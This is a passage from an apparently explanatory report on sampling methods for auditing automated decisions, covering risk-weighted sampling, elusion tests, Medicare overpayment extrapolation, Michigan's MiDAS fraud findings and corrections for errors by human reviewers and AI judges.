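Here p_h is the stratum's error rate. The standard error is about 360 errors for the high-risk stratum and about 2,820 for the large stratum. The combined standard error is about 2,840, and the large stratum accounts for 98% of the variance.

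The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is a poor approximation when the sample contains so few errors. For the large stratum, it runs from about −600 to 10,400 errors, although the true number can't be negative. An exact interval based on the binomial distribution runs from about 1,000 to 14,300. For the whole population, the approximation gives 2,300 to 13,500 errors, while combining the exact limits for the two strata gives roughly 4,000 to 17,000. Relying on the approximation would therefore mean underestimating the worst plausible case by several thousand errors.

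If reviewers had found no errors among the 600, the formula would be even more misleading. It would estimate 3,000 errors with a margin of only about 700, because a stratum without observed errors adds nothing to the standard error. But by the rule of three, the large stratum could contain as many as 4,900 errors. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a document-counting service that avoids this mistake by reporting an upper limit when a sample contains no matches. Meta samples views on Facebook and Instagram more heavily where it expects violations, and it also publishes only upper limits for the rarest kinds of violation.

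### Dividing the reviews between the groups

Reviewing more of the risky cases doesn't necessarily make the overall estimate more precise. The table compares four ways of allocating 1,000 reviews, assuming true error rates of 15% and 0.5%. Its margins of error use the normal approximation, so they are only accurate enough for comparing designs.

| Reviews of high-risk / other decisions | Errors expected in the sample | Margin on the estimated total |
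|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample, about 20 / 980 | 8 | ±5,500 |
| 94 / 906 | 19 | ±4,700 |
| 400 / 600 | 63 | ±5,600 |
| 800 / 200 | 121 | ±9,600 |

The agency's split of 400 and 600 gives a slightly less precise estimate than a simple random sample, but it yields 63 errors to study instead of eight, which may well be worth the lost precision. The most precise split, called Neyman allocation, assigns reviews to each stratum in proportion to N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)). Here, that means 94 and 906 reviews.

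Neyman allocation requires the monitor to know the error rates beforehand. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider that generally infeasible for a deployed system, so they divide reviews in proportion to each stratum's size. An agency that samples every quarter could reasonably use last quarter's rates as a guide, as long as it keeps plenty of reviews in the large stratum in case those rates have changed.

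### How Pinterest weights its daily sample

Dividing decisions into two strata by risk score is crude, because a decision just below the threshold gets the same treatment as one with almost no risk. The image-sharing platform Pinterest instead uses the score to set each item's chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run daily for more than a year. The system estimates the share of each day's views that went to content violating a given policy, so an image with a million views counts a million times as much as an image with one view.

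For every item j with at least one view that day, the system calculates a weight:

w_j = C_j^ν × (s_j^γ + ε)

C_j is the number of views and s_j is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection. Setting both to 0 gives every item the same chance, and Pinterest's production system sets both to 1. The small constant ε lets even items with negligible scores enter the sample. New items often have no score yet, so the system assigns them a substitute, such as the day's median score. Dividing an item's weight by the sum of all weights gives p_j, the chance that a single draw selects it.

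A language model labels the selected items, and its mistakes may require a correction of their own. The risk score affects only selection, never the label. If Y_i is 1 when the item in draw i violates the policy and 0 when it doesn't, the estimated share of violating views is:

θ̂ = Σ (C_i × Y_i ÷ p_i) ÷ Σ (C_i ÷ p_i)

Statisticians call this the Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator. Dividing by p_i is called inverse-probability weighting. An item with twice the chance of selection turns up twice as often in repeated samples, so each appearance gets half the weight. To estimate its error rate, the agency would set C_i to 1 for every decision, so that each decision counts once. If all flagged decisions have one probability of selection and all other decisions have another, the estimator gives the same 0.79% as before.

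The same sample can also be used to estimate rates for different segments. The system stores how many of each selected item's views came from each country, part of the app or other segment. To estimate the rate for a segment, it replaces C_i with the views from that segment and leaves p_i unchanged. The agency could break down its sample by language or regional office in the same way, but the estimates would be much less precise. An office that handles 5% of the unflagged decisions would have about 30 of the 600 reviews, and finding no errors in 30 reviews is compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%. Pinterest can use finer breakdowns because, in the paper's examples, it labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy area.

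Very unequal weights reduce precision, because a handful of cases can dominate the estimate. Pinterest's dashboards therefore show an effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative:

effective sample size = (Σ a_i)² ÷ Σ a_i², where a_i = C_i ÷ p_i

For the agency's 1,000 reviews, of which 400 have a weight of 50 and 600 have a weight of 1,633, the formula gives about 624. This is a rough guide, since the formula uses only the weights and ignores where the errors are. Judged by its standard error, the agency's sample is about as precise as a simple random sample of 970.

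The evidence for Pinterest's gains comes partly from production and partly from simulation. In production, Dobi and colleagues compared risk-weighted samples with samples weighted only by views, at the same labelling budget. In three policy areas, the share of violations was 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as high in the risk-weighted samples. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential, and the paper doesn't report how much the intervals narrowed in production.

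The figures on precision come from a simulation with 300,000 invented items, of which 0.5% violated a policy. With 10,000 draws, raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. Narrowing the interval that much by labeling more items instead would take roughly 3.4 times as many labels. The elevenfold increase in production therefore does not imply an elevenfold gain in precision.

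Pinterest also found that its estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. The agency should be similarly wary of using appeals instead of sampling, since people who don't realise a decision is wrong have no reason to appeal.

### Estimating what a filter misses

The same reviews can also measure the risk score's sensitivity, which is the share of all errors that it flags. Here that is 3,000 ÷ 7,900, or 38%. Reviewing only flagged cases cannot produce this figure, because the errors that the score misses are all in the unflagged cases.

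The agency's 600 reviews of unflagged decisions amount to what lawyers call an elusion test. In American lawsuits, parties must hand over relevant documents from collections that can run to millions, and software often selects which ones people read. In an elusion test, reviewers examine a random sample of the documents the software did not select, called the null set, to estimate how many relevant ones it missed.

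Such tests are often based on very few finds. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, gives an example in which a sample of 1,078 discarded documents contains three relevant ones. The discard pile could then hold anywhere from 60 to 810 relevant documents. Because the search has already found about 4,000, its sensitivity (lawyers call it recall) is between 83% and 99%. The agency's three errors leave a similar relative uncertainty about how many errors its score missed, but the score flagged only about 3,000, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from about 17% to 75%.

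Accurately measuring how many errors a filter misses takes many known errors. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) suggests a target of about 100 for testing an AI scanner. At an error rate of 0.79%, the agency would need about 12,700 random reviews to find that many. *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026) used a smaller sample to audit a keyword filter for newspaper articles, with 480 flagged articles and 120 near misses. It reports the accuracy of the flags to within three or four percentage points, but gives no figure for recall because 120 near misses were too few to estimate it. It also warns that anyone who revises the filter using this sample needs a fresh one to test the revision.

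A larger sample from the null set (the unread documents) won't correct for any mistakes people made in the documents they read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example with five million documents. Reviewers marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and nobody read the other four million. A sample of 2,000 unread documents contains 40 relevant ones, which projects to 80,000 across all four million. Recall therefore appears to be 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%.

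In samples of 500 from each of the two piles that people had read, only 90% of the documents marked relevant were relevant, and 40% of those marked irrelevant were relevant too. The search thus found 225,000 of the 605,000 relevant documents, and recall falls to 37%.

Douglas Forrest, the article's author, has advised plaintiffs' lawyers, who tend to benefit from stricter tests, and he chose these numbers to make a point. But he also reports a real case from a study by the law firm Redgrave. An elusion sample suggested that a conventional software-assisted review had 100% recall. An expert who checked a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how the review had classified each document, estimated recall at 64%. The software's discard pile was clean, but human reviewers had rejected relevant documents that the software had shown them. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that a generative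 AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents in the same collection of 45,004.

Courts have not settled on one rule. *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (eDiscovery Today, 2025) reports an April 2025 ruling by a New Jersey judge on how the company Express Scripts should validate its review. According to ACEDS, the judge would not accept an elusion sample alone and required sampling from the full collection. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) discusses a June 2026 case in which LinkedIn used AI to make the final decisions on relevance. People checked samples from each category, and the court refused to make the company disclose its elusion estimates because the plaintiffs had not pointed to a specific deficiency.

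The agency should sample the flagged decisions that caseworkers have already checked, as well as the unflagged ones. If caseworkers reviewed all 20,000 flagged decisions and caught only 2,000 of the 3,000 errors in them, the score and the caseworkers together would stop 25% of all errors, not 38%.

### When weighting backfires

Weighting the sample too heavily toward high-scoring items can make the estimate less precise. In Pinterest's simulation, raising γ from 1 to 4 increased the share of violations in the sample to 20% but made the interval 2.9 times as wide. The effective sample size fell to about 1% of the number of draws because a few low-scoring items carried very large weights. Dobi and colleagues recommend running a pilot for a few days with and without risk weighting, then using the smallest γ that produces enough violations.

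A score can also direct reviews to the wrong cases. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro compared sampling methods on six datasets. On the breast cancer dataset, with 50 reviews, weighting by a poorly aligned score was 0.92 times as efficient as simple random sampling, give or take 0.07. Combining the same score with strata raised the efficiency to 1.65 times that of simple random sampling. The fairness assessment in the British Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) found that the model referred some age groups more often even though officials confirmed fraud less often among them.

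The most dangerous case is a new kind of failure that gets a low risk score. Suppose an update causes the agency's system to misread a redesigned form, which makes 2,000 decisions wrong. Because the score is based on older errors, it rates the risk of each of these decisions at 0.001, compared with an average of 0.02. If the monitor makes 1,000 draws in proportion to the score, the chance of selecting any of them is about 10%. With a simple random sample of 1,000, it would be 86%.

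If one of these decisions enters the weighted sample, it represents 20,000 decisions. The monitor will therefore usually miss the fault, and otherwise overestimate its frequency at least tenfold. The estimator is still unbiased, in that its average over many repeated samples is correct, but the agency draws only one sample. Nine samples in ten miss the fault, and in those neither the confidence interval nor the effective sample size indicates that anything was missed.

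Weighting is much safer when a fixed share of the sample is drawn without using the score. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this technique, called defensive sampling, to test language models that rarely fail. If the agency made a fifth of its draws completely at random, no decision could count for more than five times its weight in a simple random sample, and the chance of catching the form fault would rise from 10% to about 38%. The stratified design, with 600 ordinary random reviews of unflagged decisions, would have about a 71% chance of catching it.

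Weighting cannot correct for cases that had no chance of selection, such as unflagged decisions when an agency reviews only flagged ones. A monitor also can't easily reconstruct the selection probabilities later if nobody saved the scores when drawing the sample.

The random reviews are also better data for updating the score. A score updated using only the cases it selected will probably keep missing the same errors. According to Henderson and colleagues, the IRS fits its main risk model to the random audits and leaves out the risk-selected ones.

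## Projecting sample results onto all decisions

One regional office of the benefits agency makes 50,000 decisions a year. Reviewers check a simple random sample of 100 and find two errors, so the best estimate is that 2% of the office's decisions are wrong, or 1,000 a year. The monitor also has to work out how far off this estimate could be, and whether the sample justifies a projection at all.

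### Intervals for error rates

As with the agency's stratified sample, the textbook interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors works badly here because the sample contains so few errors. It runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, and its upper end is too low.

The formula uses the observed error rate to estimate how much samples vary, so a sample that happens to contain too few errors gives both a low estimate and a narrow interval. If the true rate is 2%, the 95% interval includes it in only about 87% of samples of 100. Almost all the samples whose intervals exclude it contain no errors.

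Edwin Wilson published a better method in 1927. The monitor considers every possible true rate p and keeps those that lie close enough to the observed rate p̂, using the scatter that p itself would produce:

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² × p(1 − p) ÷ n

Solving for p gives the two ends of the Wilson interval:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson's exact interval, from 1934, uses binomial probabilities instead of an approximation. For two errors in a sample of 100, the lower end is the error rate at which two or more errors would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper end is the rate at which two or fewer would have that probability. The rule of three applies the same reasoning to a sample with no errors, but puts the whole 5% at the upper end.

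| Method | 95% interval for 2 errors in 100 | Wrong decisions out of 50,000 | Samples whose interval contains a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | −0.7% to 4.7% | −370 to 2,370 | 87% |
| Wilson | 0.6% to 7.0% | 280 to 3,500 | 95% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.2% to 7.0% | 120 to 3,520 | 98% |

The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of samples whatever that rate is, so it is usually wider than necessary. The Wilson interval contains the true rate in close to 95% of samples on average, but in fewer than 95% at some true rates. Wilson is a sensible default for routine reports, and Clopper–Pearson is easier to defend when someone is likely to contest the result.

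The textbook interval is acceptable once the sample contains enough errors and correct decisions, commonly at least ten of each. For 23 errors in 457 reviews, the textbook interval is 3.0% to 7.0% and the Wilson interval is 3.4% to 7.4%. These methods assume a simple random sample, so in a stratified sample they apply only within each stratum.

### Projecting amounts of money

An agency may also want to know how much money its wrong decisions cost. Counting errors isn't enough, because one error may cost five euros and another five thousand.

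The HHS Office of Inspector General shows the calculation for the physician whose case had the three-page sampling plan. Investigators suspected the physician of improperly billing for an extra service in 2,100 claims over three years, and drew 50 of them at random. A medical coder compared each claim with the patient's records, and an investigator entered the amount overpaid, which was zero if the claim was correct. The projected total was $68,955, which implies an average overpayment of about $32.84 per sampled claim:

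estimated total = N × average overpayment = 2,100 × $32.84 ≈ $68,955

The standard error of this total depends on s, the standard deviation of the 50 amounts:

standard error = N × (s ÷ √n) × √(1 − n/N)

The published interval implies that s was about $25 and the standard error about $7,480. The investigators used 90% confidence, with a multiplier of 1.677 instead of the usual 1.645 because they had to estimate the spread from the same small sample. This gives a margin of about $12,540 either way and an interval from $56,417 to $81,492. The Department of Justice used the estimate in negotiations that ended in a settlement.

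The 90% applies to the interval, not the estimate, and people often misunderstand this. *What Providers Need to Know About Statistical Sampling & Extrapolation*, a leaflet on audits from the Wisconsin Department of Health Services, tells health providers that the estimate "would be correct 90% of the time", but an estimate of $68,955 will almost never be exactly correct.

### Why auditors demand the lower limit

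The physician might owe less than $68,955. To allow for this, contractors who audit claims for Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, should in most situations demand the lower limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval for the amount owed, according to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) manual revision *Updates of Chapters 4 and 8 in Publication (Pub.) 100-08* (2023).

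Using a one-sided limit raises the demand. The interval from $56,417 to $81,492 is two-sided, so the true total would lie below its lower end in about 5% of samples and above its upper end in another 5%. With a one-sided 90% lower limit, the true total would lie below the limit in about 10% of samples. The multiplier for that limit is 1.299, which gives a demand of about $59,200. An auditor who used the software's $56,417 would demand about $2,800 less than the Medicare convention allows.

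CMS justifies the convention by saying that the demand is very likely to be less than the provider actually owes, and that the government can recover a reasonable amount without the large sample that a more precise estimate would require. Contractors may still demand the full estimate if it is precise enough and they have sound statistical reasons. The private insurer Fallon Health also uses the one-sided limit. CMS's *Medicare Program Integrity Manual* (2024) is a later revision of the same chapter, so anyone disputing a demand needs to check the version that applied at the time.

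Under this convention, a smaller sample usually reduces the amount the auditor can demand. If the investigators had reviewed 200 claims and found the same average and spread, the lower limit would have been about $64,300. The extra 150 reviews would have raised the demand by $5,100, or $34 per review, and checking a medical record may well cost more than that.

Before copying the convention, the benefits agency should ask who would bear the cost of a mistake. The lower limit protects families when the agency is reclaiming money from them. But if the agency is setting aside money to compensate families it wrongly refused, the lower limit would probably leave the fund too small, so the upper limit is the cautious choice.

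### How providers contest projections

Projected demands can be large enough to bankrupt a provider, according to ICD10monitor's *The Evolution of the Medicare Program Integrity Manual*. The trade publication adds that the statisticians providers hire are almost uniformly horrified by the auditors' work. They work for one side, but some of their objections have merit.

One objection is that when amounts are skewed, finding a larger overpayment can lower the one-sided lower limit. If one of the physician's 50 claims had been overpaid by $2,000 instead of about $33, the estimated total would have more than doubled, to about $152,000, but the lower limit would have fallen from $59,200 to about $45,000, because the outlier increases the standard error even more than the estimate. With an overpayment of $10,000, the limit would be negative. Auditors therefore have their own reasons to deal with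 outliers, and the HHS Office of Inspector General recommends putting very large claims in a separate stratum or reviewing all of them.

Skew can also hurt the provider. If all 2,100 claims were for $100 and 95% of them should not have been paid at all, a random sample of 50 would have about a 28% chance of containing at most one correct claim. In all those samples, the lower limit would exceed the true overpayment, although the stated risk of that is 10%. The textbook interval fails again, this time because correct claims are rare. CMS acknowledges that standard methods can't guarantee 90% confidence in all circumstances but considers them generally appropriate. If the lower limit exceeds the total the provider was paid, contractors must reduce the demand to that amount.

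Ignoring the sampling design can cause a much larger error. In one of the Wisconsin leaflet's examples, auditors reviewed 64 of 1,757 claims and found $181,979 in overpayments. Multiplying the average overpayment by 1,757 would give $5.0 million, three times the $1.62 million the provider received. The auditors estimated $838,370. The sampled claims averaged about $4,500, compared with $920 for all claims, so the auditors had probably drawn large claims more often.

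Providers also challenge the list from which auditors drew the sample. They commonly ask for the numbered list, the random-number seed and the files showing how the auditors built the list. If the list omits 500 of the 1,500 claims in dispute, the auditors can't extend the result to those 500.

The two sets of guidance differ on missing records. CMS treats a sampled claim as an overpayment if the provider doesn't supply the requested records. The HHS Office of Inspector General, writing for fraud investigators, sees no easy solution when documents have been destroyed, for example by a flood, because treating the affected claims as correct could greatly understate the fraud.

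The CMS rule makes sense where the provider is responsible for keeping the records and could otherwise benefit from losing them. The benefits agency keeps its own files, so by the same logic it should count missing files as errors, at least when it reports a cautious figure.

Some statisticians argue that auditors must adjust their estimates when several sampled claims concern the same patient. The HHS Office of Inspector General replies with an example of two patients, one with 500 correct claims and the other with 1,000 wrong ones. If auditors draw claims at random, the estimate is as precise as it would be with 1,500 separate patients, because the randomness comes from which claims are drawn. The same reasoning applies to AI errors with a shared cause, such as the arrears fault, as long as the monitor draws individual decisions and projects only onto the list they were drawn from. To predict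 next year's errors, the monitor must also assume that the system and its cases won't change.

According to CMS's *Guidance Regarding the Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation* (2019), a properly executed probability sample is always "valid", even if it is small; a small sample is merely less precise. An appeal must show an error in the method that affects the amount owed, and a contractor's departure from the manual is not necessarily enough. The law firm Morgan Lewis viewed the guidance more favourably in *CMS Makes Significant Changes in Statistical Sampling Methodology for Overpayment Estimation* (2019), writing that it gave providers more opportunity to examine the contractor's method.

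Appeals can go from the contractors to an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council and a federal court. If a decision on appeal rejects the sampling method, the contractor may be able to correct the method and recalculate the total. Otherwise, the contractor can recover only the overpayments found in the sampled claims or carry out a new review. If the decision upholds the method but reverses the finding on a particular claim, the contractor must recalculate the total. Each of the physician's 50 sampled claims represented 42 claims, so overturning a single $100 finding would have reduced the estimated total by $4,200.

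### Michigan's fraud findings

These disputes suggest four conditions for a projection:

- Every case in the population had a known, non-zero chance of selection.
- Reviewers resolved the sampled cases, or the estimate openly allows for those they couldn't resolve.
- The calculation follows the sampling design.
- The conclusion uses the same population, unit and standard of error as the review.

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used its unemployment insurance system, MiDAS, to identify fraud and assess penalties, which could be four times the benefits paid. MiDAS applied rules that the state's unemployment agency had programmed. According to the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), claimants received a fraud finding if they failed to return a questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers.

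Several later reviews examined these findings, each covering a different set of cases.

| Fraud findings examined | Number | Share not upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals decided by judges, from a 2016 state audit | Unspecified | 92% |
| Appealed cases that staff reviewed again in 2015 | 7,328 | 92% |
| Automated findings reviewed by December 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Automated findings without an appeal, final 2017 review | 40,195 | 85% |
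| Findings referred to an investigator, without an appeal, final 2017 review | 22,589 | 44% |

The judges' figure comes from FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), and the staff figure comes from FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the count behind the 93% as 20,965 of 22,427. The last two rows are the state's own results, from Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

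The two groups in the final review make up 62,784 cases. Weighting each group's rate by its size, as in a stratified estimate, gives the combined rate:

(0.85 × 40,195 + 0.44 × 22,589) ÷ 62,784 = 44,105 ÷ 62,784 = 70%

Simply averaging 85% and 44% would give 64.5%, because it would ignore the larger number of automated cases.

The 93% has nevertheless become the best-known figure. In the case study *Automated Stategraft*, law professor Kohl writes that MiDAS issued over 60,000 fraud determinations with a 93% error rate. Applied to all 62,784 cases, that rate would mean about 58,400 wrong findings, roughly 14,300 more than the final review supports. That difference is approximate because the state's percentages are rounded. SBAM, a Michigan small-business association, reports a total of 43,928 reversals, which would put the overcount closer to 14,500.

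The review that produced the 93% figure was large but not representative. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains that the agency reviewed more than 20,000 automated cases in 2016 before turning to those with staff involvement, which therefore had no chance of entering the first review. Anyone who treated the 22,427 cases as a random sample would calculate a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points but be wrong by 23 points about the rate across all 62,784 cases. A random sample of 457 from all the cases would have measured that rate to within about four points.

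Even the automated cases didn't all have the same error rate. If all 22,427 cases from the first review were among the 40,195 in the final one, the agency must have reversed about 74% of the remaining 17,768. The published sources don't confirm that overlap, and the total number of cases also changed between announcements. Michigan Public's *State review* gives 53,633 flagged cases, while the agency cited roughly 50,000 in May 2017 and finally reported 62,784. A monitor would need the case lists to reconcile these figures.

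### Why appeals are not a random sample

Appeals are a self-selected sample because claimants decide whether to appeal. People are more likely to do so if they know they did nothing wrong, have evidence or can get an advocate's help. That would make the error rate among appeals higher than the rate among all findings. But some wrongly accused people never had a real chance to appeal. Kohl writes that the agency sent notices to outdated addresses and treated its findings as final after 30 days, even if the claimant had never received the notice. The appeal results alone can't show how much these effects distort the rate.

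The outcome of an appeal is also an imperfect measure of whether the original finding was wrong. Judges upheld 8% of the fraud findings. The other 92% include cases they reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back to the agency, and a case sent back isn't a proven error. Hearings can bring out facts the agency didn't have when it made the decision. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) nevertheless reported these outcomes as a 92% error rate for MiDAS.

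The final review has the opposite gap, since it left out everyone who appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency counted another 4,955 fraud cases that were resolved on appeal. If all of those findings were wrong, the combined error rate would be 72%, and if none were, it would be 65%. The missing appeals therefore can't change the overall rate much, although the appeal results alone would have given a very misleading estimate.

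### What counted as an error in Michigan

The 70% is the share of fraud findings that the state reversed. It doesn't measure how often MiDAS was wrong across all unemployment claims, because the review didn't include claims where the system found no fraud. It is also a share of cases, not people, and one person could have several cases. Charette writes in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that more than 34,000 people were wrongly accused, but 34,000 is 85% of the 40,195 automated cases, so the article may have counted cases as people.

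The error rate depends just as much on what counts as an error. In most of the cases it reversed, the state concluded that claimants had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The fraud finding and the penalty were both wrong in these cases. The error rate would have been much lower if it had counted only mistakes about whether the claimant was overpaid.

Some reversals reflect a lack of evidence. Partway through its review of cases with staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 fraud findings, or 47.5%. In 72% of these reversals, the agency had originally averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, so someone who worked for only part of it could appear to have earned wages while claiming benefits. After the US Department of Labor disallowed this practice, the agency reversed such findings unless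 the employer supplied weekly wages, which employers often failed to do. Some of these claimants may have committed fraud, but the agency couldn't show it.

Nobody assigned cases to investigators at random, so comparing the 85% and the 44% doesn't show that involving staff cut the error rate in half. The referred cases may have been easier to judge or more likely to involve fraud. Staff involvement also didn't always mean independent judgment. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (E.D. Mich. 2020), a federal district court considered claimants whose cases may not have been fully automated. The agency had still decided those cases with its logic trees, which required a finding of fraud whenever a claimant didn't answer the questionnaire.

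## Correcting for mistakes by reviewers and AI judges

The estimates so far have mostly treated the reviewers' answers as correct. Suppose instead that the benefits agency's reviewers catch 80% of wrong decisions and also mark 3% of correct decisions as wrong. If 3% of the system's decisions are wrong, the reviewers will correctly mark 2.4% of all decisions as errors and wrongly mark another 2.9%. They will report an error rate of about 5.3%, and more than half of the decisions they mark as wrong will be correct. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be centered on 5.3% rather than 3%.

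The 80% is the reviewers' sensitivity, and the 3% is their false-positive rate. An AI judge, a model that labels or grades outputs in place of a human reviewer, also has a sensitivity and a false-positive rate. One example is the language model that labels Pinterest's daily sample.

### When two reviewers disagree

A simple check on the labels is double review, in which two people judge the same cases without seeing each other's answers. Suppose reviewers A and B both judge 500 of the agency's decisions.

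| | B: wrong | B: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| A: correct | 15 | 460 | 475 |
| Total | 30 | 470 | 500 |

They agree on 475 decisions, or 95%. That sounds reassuring, but two people who each marked a few decisions at random would agree almost as often, because they would both leave most decisions unmarked. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for this:

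κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A marks 5% of the decisions as wrong and B marks 6%. If their marks were unrelated, they would both mark 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.3% of decisions and both pass 0.95 × 0.94 = 89.3%. Chance agreement is therefore 89.6%, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.896) ÷ (1 − 0.896) = 0.52.

A kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is commonly labelled "moderate" and one of 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently doctors classify fractures near the shoulder, uses these labels but describes them as arbitrary. Kappa also depends on how common errors are. If A and B had each marked half the decisions as wrong, the same 95% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.90.

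The disagreements also affect the estimated error rate. The rate is 3% if the agency counts only decisions that both reviewers marked as errors, and 8% if it counts every decision that either reviewer marked. In a million decisions, that would be 30,000 or 80,000 errors.

Adjudication narrows this range. A more experienced person decides the 25 disputed cases, ideally without knowing who gave which answer. If the adjudicator finds ten errors among them, the total rises to 25, or 5%. This still leaves out any errors that both reviewers missed, so the adjudicator should also check a random selection of the cases on which the reviewers agreed. If the adjudicator checks 92 of the 460 decisions that both reviewers passed, a fifth of them, and finds one error, that error represents five, and the estimate rises to 6%.

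High agreement doesn't prove that the answers are right. If the agency's training taught both reviewers to count a lump sum in arrears as monthly income, they would agree perfectly and pass every case of the arrears fault.

People may also disagree because the standard is unclear. Suppose 18 of the 25 disputed decisions depend on whether a family's hardship is "exceptional", although only 40 of the 500 cases raise that question. The agency probably needs more specific criteria, and both people should then judge those cases again. If experts still disagree, the agency should report these cases separately, because statistical correction can't work for cases that have no right answer.

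### Expert-labelled test sets

To measure sensitivity and the false-positive rate, the monitor needs cases whose answers are more trustworthy than those from an ordinary review. Typically, several experts each read the full file and decide the case independently, and an adjudicator settles disputes. The monitor then gives the same cases to the reviewers or the AI judge without the answers.

A random sample usually contains too few errors for a precise estimate of a reviewer's sensitivity, the share of errors they catch. At an error rate of 3%, 500 random decisions include about 15 errors. If a reviewer catches 12 of them, the estimated sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 55% to 93%. Monitors can deliberately add more errors to the sample, because sensitivity is calculated only from the wrong decisions and the false-positive rate only from the correct ones.

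The added errors have to resemble the ones that occur in practice. An agency can only add errors that somebody has already found, and those are probably easier to spot than the ones everybody missed. If so, a test set built from them will make reviewers look better at finding errors than they are.

In principle, a monitor can estimate error rates without reference labels by comparing three judges whose mistakes are independent. Two judges are generally not enough, as Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) explain in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*. Independence is hard to achieve because judges built on the same model may well make the same mistakes. In the paper's simulations, the method's average error grew from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the judges' mistakes became more alike. When humans labelled a random 10% of cases, the average error stayed below one point.

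### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Suppose an AI judge marks 6% of the agency's decisions as wrong. Some of those marks are real errors and the rest are false alarms. If r is the judge's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate, then:

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

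true rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

With r = 0.80 and f = 0.03, the estimate is (0.06 − 0.03) ÷ (0.80 − 0.03) = 3.9%. With f = 0.05, it falls to 1.3%. Across a million decisions, this two-point increase in the false-positive rate lowers the estimate from 39,000 errors to 13,000.

The table shows the corrected rate for different values of r and f when the measured rate is 6%.

| | f = 1% | f = 3% | f = 5% |
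|---|---|---|---|
| r = 70% | 7.2% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| r = 80% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| r = 90% | 5.6% | 3.4% | 1.2% |

The false-positive rate, f, matters far more than the sensitivity here because even a small f produces many false alarms when nearly all decisions are correct. It is also hard to measure precisely. If the judge wrongly marks 9 of 300 correct decisions in a test set as errors, the estimate of f is 3%, with an interval from 1.6% to 5.6%. That uncertainty alone means the true error rate of the decisions being monitored could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5.6%.

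*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a health survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study had found that the test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave a false positive for one of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these errors gives an estimated infection rate of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The estimate would have been 5.7% if none of the 32 uninfected people had tested positive, and negative if two had.

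A negative estimate means the chosen r and f don't fit the data. The judge may behave differently on the new cases, or the test set may have been too small. Setting the result to zero and reporting it without comment would hide the problem.

Early in the coronavirus pandemic, a survey to estimate the share of residents with antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, had a similar problem. According to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*, one reanalysis put the share between 0.27% and 3.21%, and another between 0% and 2.1%. The test's false-positive rate was probably between 0.2% and 1.2%, so many of the survey's positive results could have been false.

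The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty about the judge as well as the uncertainty from sampling. If the judge labels n decisions, and the test set contains n₀ correct decisions and n₁ errors, the approximate standard error is:

√[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/n₀ + t² × r(1 − r)/n₁] ÷ (r − f)

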